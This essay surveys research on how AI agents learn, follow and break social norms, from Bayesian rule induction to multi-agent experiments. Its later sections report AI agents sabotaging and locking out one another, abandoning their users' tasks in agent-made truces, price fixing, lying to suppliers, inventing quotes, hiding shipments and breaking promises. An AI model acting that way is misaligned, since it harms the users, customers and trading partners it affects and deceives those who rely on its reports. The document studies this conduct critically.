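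In Tennenholtz's equilibria, an extra space in one program's text is enough to end cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria "very brittle" for this reason in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the other program and respond to what it does, so two programs that act alike get the same treatment even if their code differs.

Tennenholtz's program has one condition, and anyone who reads it can see what it will do. A language model consists of up to hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet work out from them how the model will act in a new situation. Comparing the files of two agents would show whether they run the same model, but not whether that model complies, because two copies of a model that withholds final payments would also match.

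The agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and notes, which may include a deadline or price limit that its principal wants to keep secret. Tennenholtz assumes that a computer runs the programs the players submitted, but an agent's operator could disclose one program and run another. With enough access, the other side could run the agent in simulated deals and count how often it complies. That would give an estimate of its behaviour, but not the certainty that program equilibrium relies on.

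### What is at stake for a language model

Sanctions work on people because they care about things that others can take away, such as money and standing. Anagnou and Salge ask whether language models have anything comparable. They define a stake by behaviour: an agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat. They also want to distinguish groups that have a norm from groups whose members merely behave alike, and propose three tests:

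1. **Regularity.** Does behaviour become more alike across the group?
2. **Social maintenance.** If researchers remove the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another, does the pattern disappear?
3. **Multiple equilibria.** If researchers run the group again under similar conditions, can it settle on a different pattern?

Animals that all drink at the only waterhole in a dry landscape pass the regularity test, but they would drink there regardless of how other animals reacted. High-frequency trading firms do react to one another, since each loses money to faster rivals. They cut the round trip for a signal between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and then to 8.5. But this competition only pushes firms to be faster, so it fails the test of multiple equilibria. Crop sharing in India fits Anagnou and Salge's idea of a norm. A survey of over 300 villages found that almost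 everyone in a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, while the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

A pattern can also pass the second test if sanctions in the same community once maintained it but have since stopped. Agents that all pay their invoices because their developer trained them to would comply without having a norm, since no agent in the group ever enforced the rule. Their compliance might be more reliable than a norm in one respect, because it wouldn't depend on what other agents did. But if the training failed in some situation, the other agents' disapproval wouldn't restore compliance.

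Language models can sustain a norm when someone gives them a stake in the outcome. In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025), agents in groups of 24 met in pairs, and each picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Each group settled on a shared name, and different groups could settle on different ones, so the result passes all three tests. The agents had a stake only because the experimenters had told them to maximise their points.

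Anagnou and Salge call this a context-level stake, because it exists only while the instruction is in the text the model is processing. They contrast it with emulated stakes, which come from training. A model may act as though approval mattered to it because it learned from text written by people who cared about approval. In a study by Bito and colleagues (2026), models voted in a simulated meeting after other participants had argued for the opposite option. Five of the six models conformed more when others could react to their choice, such as when the ballot was not secret.

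This is some evidence that social pressure affects language models, but it doesn't show that penalties would make agents comply. A sanctioned agent may apologise and promise to change, then act as before. Anagnou and Salge therefore suggest measuring actions rather than words. If a harsher sanction changes only the apology, the sanction doesn't affect anything the agent has a stake in.

### Three proposals for securing compliance

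If penalties have little effect on an agent, its developer could build compliance in. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes this for high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would remain loyal to its principal but refuse illegal orders, and it would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The law would impose duties directly on the agent without giving it the rights of a person. Built-in compliance would work even in a single unobserved deal, where reputation and fines have no effect.

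O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect agents to follow the law by default. Developers can't yet guarantee that an agent does what its principal intends, so even an honest principal's agent may break the law. An agent that followed its principal's intentions perfectly would break the law if a dishonest principal wanted it to. They would rather have agents follow the law than values that developers choose, because the law has more democratic legitimacy. When Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, many people objected that a company was imposing its employees' politics on users.

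The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to make the training reliable. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as intended, undermines the assumption that developers can build lasting legal compliance into them. O'Keefe and colleagues' own argument supports this objection, since the methods that fail to make agents follow their principals' intentions may also fail to make them follow the law.

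Even reliable training would leave gaps. An agent that had learned only criminal and constitutional law might still withhold a caterer's last payment, because that is normally just a breach of contract. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) warns of trading bots that obey the letter of financial regulations while exploiting their spirit. Perfect obedience could also be a problem. Participants at the workshop on law-following AI noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Some also feared that putting duties on agents would shift responsibility away from their developers.

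According to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, no set of rules can cover every situation an agent will face. An agent that chooses suppliers for a retailer, for example, may have to decide whether to drop one that people on social media accuse of not paying taxes, or one that a lower court has found guilty of it. People handle such cases by predicting how their community would judge each option. The essay proposes that agents have the same ability, which it calls normative competence. They should detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. To help them, new public institutions would publish examples of acceptable conduct and answer agents' questions as they arise.

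The essay measures competence by comparing an agent with one that already knows the local rules. The smaller the average difference in results across many communities, the more competent the agent. This difference can shrink only so far if agents can learn some rules only by breaking them and being punished.

But an agent that predicts punishment well can also predict when it will escape punishment. The essay therefore adds a second requirement, normative compliance, or following the community's rules even when a violation is unlikely to bring a sanction. It proposes measuring this by counting how many more punishable acts an agent commits than a fully compliant one would, including acts that go unpunished. Developers would still have to train the agent to comply when nobody is monitoring it, and that training may be no more reliable than training it to follow the law.

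Hadfield and Koh put more weight on institutions outside the agent. The law could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for its acts. Alternatively, it could treat agents somewhat like corporations, with assets of their own that courts can seize. Regulators could license agents for fields such as law and finance after testing them, or allow them to trade only on platforms that monitor them. These institutions don't require the agent to have good motives. They extend the approach of Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which a public classification of wrongs makes cheating costly for a self-interested seller.

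Penalties work only if someone responds to the incentives they create. As Hadfield and Koh note, nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising, so seizing assets held in its name may have no effect on what it does. Penalties for the operator have a different weakness, since few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. If operators were liable for everything their agents do, those who couldn't control an agent would at least have a reason to stop using it.

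## How an agent can infer rules by assuming that others follow them

An agent trained to follow rules can follow only the ones it knows, and many rules are unwritten or differ from place to place. People who move to a new town learn such rules largely by watching others. They notice that nobody picks the apples on a neighbour's land, and since people would normally want free apples, they conclude there must be a rule against picking them.

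In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built software agents that each assume most of the others follow one shared set of rules while pursuing their own interests. When others pass up something they could have gained from, an agent works out which rules would explain it.

### A game with rules added

A Markov game is a standard model of several agents acting in a changing environment. At each step, every agent chooses an action, the actions together change the state of the environment, and each agent receives a reward. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add rules to this model and call the result a norm-augmented Markov game.

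A rule in this game is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it violated the rule. The function needs the whole history because a single action often doesn't show whether the agent complied. For example, whether a farmer has broken the rule "pay the cleaner within 30 steps" only becomes clear after 30 steps.

A newcomer starts by giving each candidate rule a prior probability that the group almost always complies with it. In the experiments, newcomers gave each of the 68 candidate rules a prior of 0.05. Whenever another agent acts, the newcomer compares how likely that action would be with and without each rule, and raises or lowers its belief in that rule accordingly. It calculates these likelihoods by planning from the other agent's position and assuming that agents usually choose what is best for them. To keep the calculation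 manageable, it assumes that the others already know all the rules, and it updates its belief in each rule separately.

Believing in a rule doesn't by itself give an agent any reason to comply, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attach a cost C to each violation. The agent maximises

R′ = R − (sum over the rules it violates of: belief in the rule × C),

where R is its ordinary reward. An apple is worth 1 point and breaking a prohibition costs 1 point, so a forbidden apple is worth nothing to an agent that is certain of the rule. Calculating this for every combination of uncertain rules would take too long, so the agents take one of two shortcuts. Some comply with every rule that they believe with a probability of at least 0.95 and ignore the rest. Others regularly draw a random set of rules to follow, in which a rule they believe with probability 0.3 appears 30% of the time.

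The agents plan differently for prohibitions and obligations. A prohibition applies at every step, so an agent collecting apples subtracts a penalty for any forbidden move. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted has 20 steps to clean it. Once an obligation is triggered, the agent stops collecting apples and looks for the quickest way to reach the goal without breaking any prohibitions. If several obligations are outstanding, it deals with them in the order they arose.

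### A worked update

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a newcomer gives a probability of 0.1 to the rule "do not pick apples on another's land". It assumes that an agent passing a neighbour's apple will leave it alone with probability 0.95 if the rule exists, and 0.3 if it doesn't. If b is the newcomer's current belief, Bayes' rule gives its belief after seeing an agent abstain:

0.95b / (0.95b + 0.3(1 − b)).

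If the agent picks the apple instead, the two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.7.

| What the newcomer has seen | Belief that the rule exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 |
| One abstention | 0.26 |
| Two abstentions | 0.53 |
| Three abstentions | 0.78 |
| Three abstentions, then one violation | 0.20 |

The violation leaves the newcomer less convinced of the rule than it was after the first abstention. A violation is stronger evidence than an abstention because agents often leave apples alone for other reasons, but they rarely pick one if there is a rule against it. It makes no difference whether the three abstentions came from one agent or three, because the newcomer assumes that the same rules apply to everyone. This lets it learn faster in a larger group.

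### What the simulated agents learned

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world of orchards, private plots and a river. Apples grew back more slowly when few were left nearby or when the river was dirty. Three experienced agents followed five rules, including that agents must not take apples from others' land, that the cleaner must clean the river and that the farmer must pay the cleaner. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps, and the researchers ran each version 13 times.

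By the end, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the rules that the others followed, but these made up only 32% of all the rules it had accepted, down from 47% a quarter of the way through. Watching for longer uncovered more of the real rules but added spurious ones even faster. Some of the extra rules were harmless variants, such as a duty to clean the river at 40% pollution as well as at 30%. The newcomer also tended to miss the farmer's duty to pay. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, which looked to an observer much like having no duty.

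Earlier methods, which learn by trial and error, needed millions of steps. The newer method had an advantage in this comparison because its newcomer started with a list of candidate rules that included all five correct ones, could see everything that happened, and had a reasonably accurate model of the environment. The newer method also requires more computation at each step.

With the rules, the group collected more apples in total and few orchards dried out, whereas without them the number of dry orchards rose quickly.

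Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether rules outlast the agents that follow them by running groups of six in which a newcomer replaced each agent at the end of its limited lifespan. The ban on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when they lived for 600. A new cleaner could learn its duties only from the one other cleaner, whereas it could learn the prohibitions from all five other agents. The agents also redrew the set of rules they would follow every ten steps, so a cleaner often stopped cleaning the river halfway through, and its successor had little to learn from.

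In the last experiment, three agents started with no established rules. Each occasionally tried out a rule it thought unlikely, and the others took this as evidence that the rule existed, which made them more likely to follow it too. At first the agents became convinced of different rules, but they eventually agreed on several. No agent punished another, so the outcome would fail Anagnou and Salge's test of social maintenance, but it shows that agents can converge on common rules without sanctions or negotiation.

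### Learning from punishment

The agents above comply because their designers gave them a motive to avoid violations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan defend this approach because developers can often build such a motive into a machine, but they acknowledge that sanctions matter when nobody controls the other agents' goals. That is the normal situation among agents with different owners. Two earlier designs rely on punishment instead.

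In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) give every agent access to a record of each time one agent could have punished another and whether it did. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent receives a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing any other behaviour. This makes punishment more consistent, and agents learn through trial and error what to avoid.

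In one of the two games, 16 agents harvest red, green and blue berries. The larger a colour's share of the field, the faster it grows, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half of the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Each agent takes the colour of the berry it last planted but turns grey if it has been eating without planting, so free riders are easy to spot. In the other game, the group has to concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

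Groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more in both games, even after losses from punishment. They punished at least as often as groups without it, so the improvement came from punishing different behaviour. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen did somewhat worse than those with the shared record, but better than those with no classifier.

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop updating the classifiers partway through training, because otherwise the gains faded. One possible reason is that once agents had stopped doing something, the record no longer contained examples of it, so the classifiers stopped identifying it as something the group disapproved of. Similarly, a newcomer who learns only from punishment cannot learn a rule that everyone follows, because no one is punished for breaking it.

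Societies also punish people for breaking rules with no obvious purpose, such as rules about clothing or which hand to use. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, tested whether such rules could have a use. In their game, eight agents eat berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent gets only 1 point per berry. Because of the delay, agents struggle to work out which berry was responsible. The researchers compared three versions:

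- **No rule.** Agents can punish one another, but the punisher loses 20 points and the target loses 35.
- **A taboo on the poisonous berry.** Eating it changes an agent's colour in the eyes of the others. Punishing a marked agent earns the punisher 15 points.
- **A second taboo on a harmless berry.** Eating it leads to the same mark and the same punishment.

Agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry without a rule. They did learn when eating it was taboo, and they learned faster and spent less time poisoned when a harmless berry was also taboo. Köster and colleagues explain this by the difference between enforcing and complying. Catching a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so the taboo on the harmless berry gave the group extra practice at enforcement early in training. Once punishment had become quick and reliable, agents could connect it to the berry they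 had just eaten. In populations with only the important taboo, those that punished more early on also spent less time poisoned later (r = −0.79).

The second taboo raised the group's total score only in the middle of training. Enforcing a pointless rule lowers the score, which may have cancelled out the benefit later on. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that the result also depends on agents having to learn how to punish. Developers could instead program an agent to report violations, and it would need no practice.

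*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) gives a reason that could still apply to such agents. In its model, agents are unsure whether enough members of their group would punish a violation. Arbitrary rules give them more chances to find out, and groups with more arbitrary rules do better if following those rules has no drawbacks.

Köster and colleagues chose the taboos in the poisoned-berry game, and the software marked every violator, so their agents never had to work out the rules. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had to infer them, but both groups of agents trained for hundreds of millions of steps, far more than an agent could take to learn the customs of a new market.

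### Language models as newcomers

Language models already know many human rules, so testing whether they can learn a new one requires inventing it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, made up 50 arbitrary rules, such as leaving by the left door or never moving on two turns in a row. A model spends 200 steps in a simulated café, bank or other public place, among agents who mostly follow the rule being tested. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks it. The model then has to complete new tasks there without ever breaking the rule.

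The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of trials, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. The best human attempts on a sample of the rules succeeded in 88% of cases.

The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without a penalty, but dropped the idea only after receiving a penalty itself. A Bayesian agent would have dropped it after a handful of such moves. Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, and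 it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

Learning mainly from its own mistakes is a serious weakness in an agent that handles real transactions, because each mistake causes someone a loss. It would also be a poor way to learn rules where a first violation leads to exclusion.

### When the assumption is wrong

Others may behave alike for a reason that has nothing to do with rules. Suppose the apples on the neighbours' land are sour, so agents leave them alone 95% of the time whether or not there is a rule. Abstentions are then no evidence of a rule. But a newcomer that doesn't know about the taste, and still assumes that agents would leave the apples alone only 30% of the time without a rule, will be 78% sure of the rule after three abstentions, just as before. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation, newcomers similarly concluded that nobody was allowed to move when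 the river was more than 55% polluted. In fact, regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty.

One remedy is to test a suspected rule. Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, adapted the Bayesian method for hospitals, where acting on a spurious rule could harm patients. Their agents try out rules in a simulated clinic before relying on them, and change their beliefs more gradually. The agents learned two real treatment protocols from a list that also contained 30 decoys, without forming a strong belief in any decoy. Testing works for medical protocols because following a good one improves treatment. It would help less with a rule such as which side of the corridor to walk on, which has no effect an agent could measure except other people's reactions.

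Evidence on whether language models confuse habits with rules is mixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and its success rate stayed at 100% for six of the eight. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result in a group of models that debate exam questions and share their answers only with those who follow an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Newcomers copied the members' meaningless habits along with the rule, even when the researchers penalised them for it. The type of sanction may explain the difference. The red cross in the first study immediately shows which move was wrong, whereas a member's refusal to answer doesn't show what the newcomer left out.

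The method also fails when agents break the rule too often. With the probabilities in the worked example, a newcomer's belief in the rule will tend towards zero if agents leave the apples alone less than about 70% of the time, even if they all accept that the rule exists. A newcomer needs to know what agents think others ought to do as well as how they behave.

Reactions to violations can be evidence that a rule exists. Suppose others punish 60% of violations if there is a rule against picking apples, and attack apple pickers 5% of the time for unrelated reasons if there isn't. A newcomer that is 78% sure of the rule and sees someone pick an apple and get punished is still 75% sure. If nobody reacts, its belief falls to 10%. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that their framework could treat sanctions as evidence in this way, although their experiments didn't.

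More troubling, a newcomer can learn a harmful rule if the population follows one. The Bayesian update doesn't depend on whether a rule is good, so the newcomer would learn to shun a minority as readily as to respect property. It then complies, and the next newcomer counts its behaviour as further evidence of the rule. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's three agents developed their own rules, one of the most common, in about 61% of runs, was to stand still when the river was more than 55% polluted, which is when it most needs cleaning. Punishment doesn't prevent this either. Some of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups settled on planting blue berries, which every member liked less than red or green.

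Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that agents should follow learned rules in familiar situations and reason about a rule's purpose in new ones. Edelman and colleagues likewise want AI systems to represent why people hold a value, such as that honesty matters because it makes trust possible. They point out that a system that records only what people prefer would treat the abolition of slavery as an arbitrary change of taste. A record of which acts comply with a rule also leaves out the reasons for the rule.

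But an agent that followed only the rules it could justify would also break some useful ones. The agents in the poisoned-berry game never learned why the taboo helped them, and those without one kept eating the poison.

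## What AI agents do when a rule stands in their way

An agent may break a known rule if following it costs money or keeps the agent from finishing a task. Researchers have put language models in charge of shared fish stocks, software projects and simulated shops to see when this happens. The results depend heavily on the model and its instructions, and newer models don't always behave better than older ones.

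### Shared resources

In GovSim (2024), groups of five agents shared a fishery or a similar resource, with no outside authority to limit what they took. Weaker models used up the resource within a few rounds, and only the most capable ones made it last, according to *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026). The models tested are now several generations old.

Yehia and colleagues also describe an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), who let agents choose between a group that punished free riders and one that had no enforcement. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o joined the group with sanctions and cooperated. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to choose the group without sanctions and exploit it. Their greater ability to calculate may simply make them quicker to work out that free riding benefits them.

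Both experiments told agents how their actions affected their payoffs, so a model that had read about such games in training might have repeated a textbook answer. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a 2026 conference paper by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, therefore leaves this information out. Its agents decide each round how much effort to put into fishing. They must eat a fixed amount and starve if their savings fall below zero. They see how many fish are left and how a few other agents have done, can pay to punish someone, and vote on a group rule written in ordinary language.

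If R is the stock left after fishing, K the most fish the lake can hold and r the growth rate, the stock grows before the next round by

rR(1 − R/K).

The stock grows fastest, by rK/4 per round, when the lake is half full. The largest catch the lake can replace each round is therefore 5% of its capacity in the harsh version of the game (r = 0.2) and 15% in the rich version (r = 0.6). Agents had to find a safe catch by trial and error. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

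Gupta and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, with ten runs per condition. In the rich lake, groups running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, often lasted nearly all 50 rounds, while groups running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o lasted about 30. Some groups of smaller models starved because they started out believing in preserving the lake and caught too little. In the harsh lake, the smaller models failed early whatever they believed at the start.

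With three of the models, the researchers also switched off parts of the game.

| What agents could do | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Neither vote on a group rule nor learn from others' results | 16 rounds |
| Learn from others' results only | 18 rounds |
| Vote on a group rule only | 27 rounds |

Learning from successful neighbours helped little, probably because the most successful fisher in the short run is often the one who overfishes. Voting helped much more, although how much depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 17 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32. Groups that began with selfish beliefs and had only voting lasted 38 rounds, so starting out selfish didn't prevent agents from agreeing on a workable rule.

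DeepSeek-R1's success may be consistent with the free riding that Piedrahita and colleagues found in reasoning models, because the two games reward foresight differently. Even a selfish agent gains from restraint if it looks far enough ahead, since emptying the lake would soon leave it with nothing to eat. In a public goods game, a free rider can do well for as long as others keep contributing.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

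Agents can also come into conflict while doing ordinary work. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one Python program and told each copy to rewrite it in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched for four hours to see how the agents reacted to one another.

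The rule at stake was an unwritten one, that you don't wreck a colleague's work to finish your own. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They blocked one another's access, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own software so that the others would leave it alone. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

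| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up and refused to take part. |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. |
| Not settled | The agents had not resolved the conflict when the episode ended. |

With Mythos 5, the newest model Anthropic mentions in this experiment, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Agents reached truces when they realised that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. Many of these agents then apologised to one another in notes, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

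The 98% figure describes how the episodes ended, and the agents may have done a good deal of damage before then. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model doesn't necessarily coordinate better, and can use force sooner.

Agents may also reach a truce at their users' expense. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. After it won, the other two handed over the program and abandoned what their users had asked for, though neither user had agreed to the contest or its terms.

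### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. Matching names are harmless, but agents that all choose to use the same shared resource can quickly exhaust it.

In a test by Anthropic, AI agents submitted jobs to a system that could process only a limited number. Each agent wanted its own jobs accepted, and the agents had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. An agent that sent fewer requests would have left more room for everyone but had little chance of getting its own jobs accepted. Anthropic suggests that a common forum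 where agents can agree on a protocol might help, depending on their instructions and the model's readiness to collaborate.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy, then all defected at once and lost much of their reward. Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't say in which round the agents defected. If they knew the game was about to end, they may have reasoned that the others would have little chance to punish them for defecting.

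Agents that act alike can avoid this result. If two captains in the quota game always make the same choice, they either both comply or both overfish, and each does better when both comply. Identical agents that understood this would have a better reason to comply than two strangers. But because they act alike, none of them will comply if their shared strategy is a bad one.

### Running a vending machine

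The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation that gives each model $500, a vending machine and a year to make as much money as possible. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. They can agree on prices, which would be illegal between real competitors in many countries. They must also deal with suppliers and with customers who want refunds.

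Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were among the AI agents that ran competing vending machines in a July 2026 game. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Sol then charged $2.14. Customers in the game nearly always choose the cheapest machine, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

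If three sellers keep to the agreed price and share the customers equally, each earns about 22 cents per customer who comes to the location. A seller who undercuts the others by a cent earns 64 cents per customer until they respond. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but didn't report it, then matched the new price. Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5. Management answered every report with the same message, saying that it might or might not act, but it never intervened.

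According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Breaking a truce isn't always bad, because a truce among sellers can be an agreement to keep prices high, and customers pay less when a seller breaks it by undercutting the others.

The Claude models' record changed several times during 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (both 2026) cover the spring and early summer, and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers September.

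| Claude model | Price fixing | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Yes | Lied about paying refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a rival's prices |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Yes, but less often | No deception or attempts to gain power over rivals |
| Fable 5 (June) | Started every cartel in five arena games | Lied to a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it |
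| Opus 5 (July) | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games | Invented quotes and paid $8.54 in refunds over six games |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | Considered it about thirty times and always refused | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic traced the earlier misconduct to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and left both out of Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the bad behaviour then disappeared, which slightly overstates the improvement, since Andon Labs still found price fixing. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed to raise its drink prices by about 34% and later wrote that the collusion had held perfectly.

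Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted prices about twice as high from suppliers. One would expect this if the missing training had taught the model to stand up to hostile agents. But the training change may not explain all of the decline, since Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much it could reason, possibly because it then had to compress its memory less often.

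Fable 5 came out less than two weeks after the tests of Opus 4.8, and much of the misconduct returned. In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this wide would still appear in about one comparison in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, although a larger share of its emails were about coordinating prices.

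Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" and then pursued it later in the same run. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs suggests that the model may avoid the violations that are easiest to detect rather than the most harmful ones, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel because it was risky and probably against the rules, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 refused, citing ethics and integrity.

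Other developers' models also changed between versions. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers, and GPT-6 Astra never lied. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, and wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it told a supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda it was buying elsewhere for $1.35. The supplier matched the invented price. But dishonesty was not necessary to do well. GPT-6 Astra earned the highest average in the single-player version, $15,515, compared with $9,235 for Opus 5.5.

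### Trading real goods

None of this conflict arose in Project Deal, the market in which agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Before the trading, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Participants rated the fairness of their deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal favoured neither side.

Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market alongside the real one. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, a smaller model, instead of a Claude Opus 4.5 agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $38 with a Haiku agent and $65 with an Opus agent. Participants still rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05. A principal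 may therefore not notice when an agent gets a poor deal, let alone when it breaches its duty of loyalty.

Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be friendly. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices after accounting for the aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. One agent invented a personal life, telling another agent it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects it was imitating a human online.

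Project Deal shows that agents can reach agreements that people are willing to honour. But the agents had no opportunity to break one, for instance by keeping a snowboard they had sold. Anthropic also notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

### Keeping promises

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models keep their promises. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, played six games in groups of three to five. In each game, a model learned what it and the other players had announced they would do, then chose its action in private. It played each game only once and faced no penalty for changing its mind.

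The models departed from the action they had announced in 56.6% of cases. Group size changed this rate by only about one percentage point. Shi and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and found that most of the models usually didn't mention that they were breaking a promise. The researchers think this looks more like unreflective pursuit of the highest payoff than deliberate deception.

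But the 56.6% rate includes broken promises that hurt nobody. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player must accept a loss or everyone suffers a larger one. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can drop out and avoid the loss without harming the group, but if only one has, dropping out harms everyone, including that player. In a public goods game, by contrast, every broken promise that benefits the player who breaks it leaves the group worse off.

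The researchers also assigned the promises, so no model had chosen to make one. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That is plausible, but a model might treat an assigned promise as just another part of the game. In ContractSim, however, agents had agreed to the terms themselves, and many still broke them.

Changing one's mind is also less serious if the other side hears about it in time. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) uses a narrower definition for negotiations between agents. An agent breaks a commitment if it publicly says something specific enough for its partner to rely on, then acts differently without first revising or withdrawing the statement. This excludes misunderstandings and plans mentioned only in an agent's private reasoning. Under this definition, a supplier that warns its customer of a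 shortage before delivery day hasn't broken its commitment.

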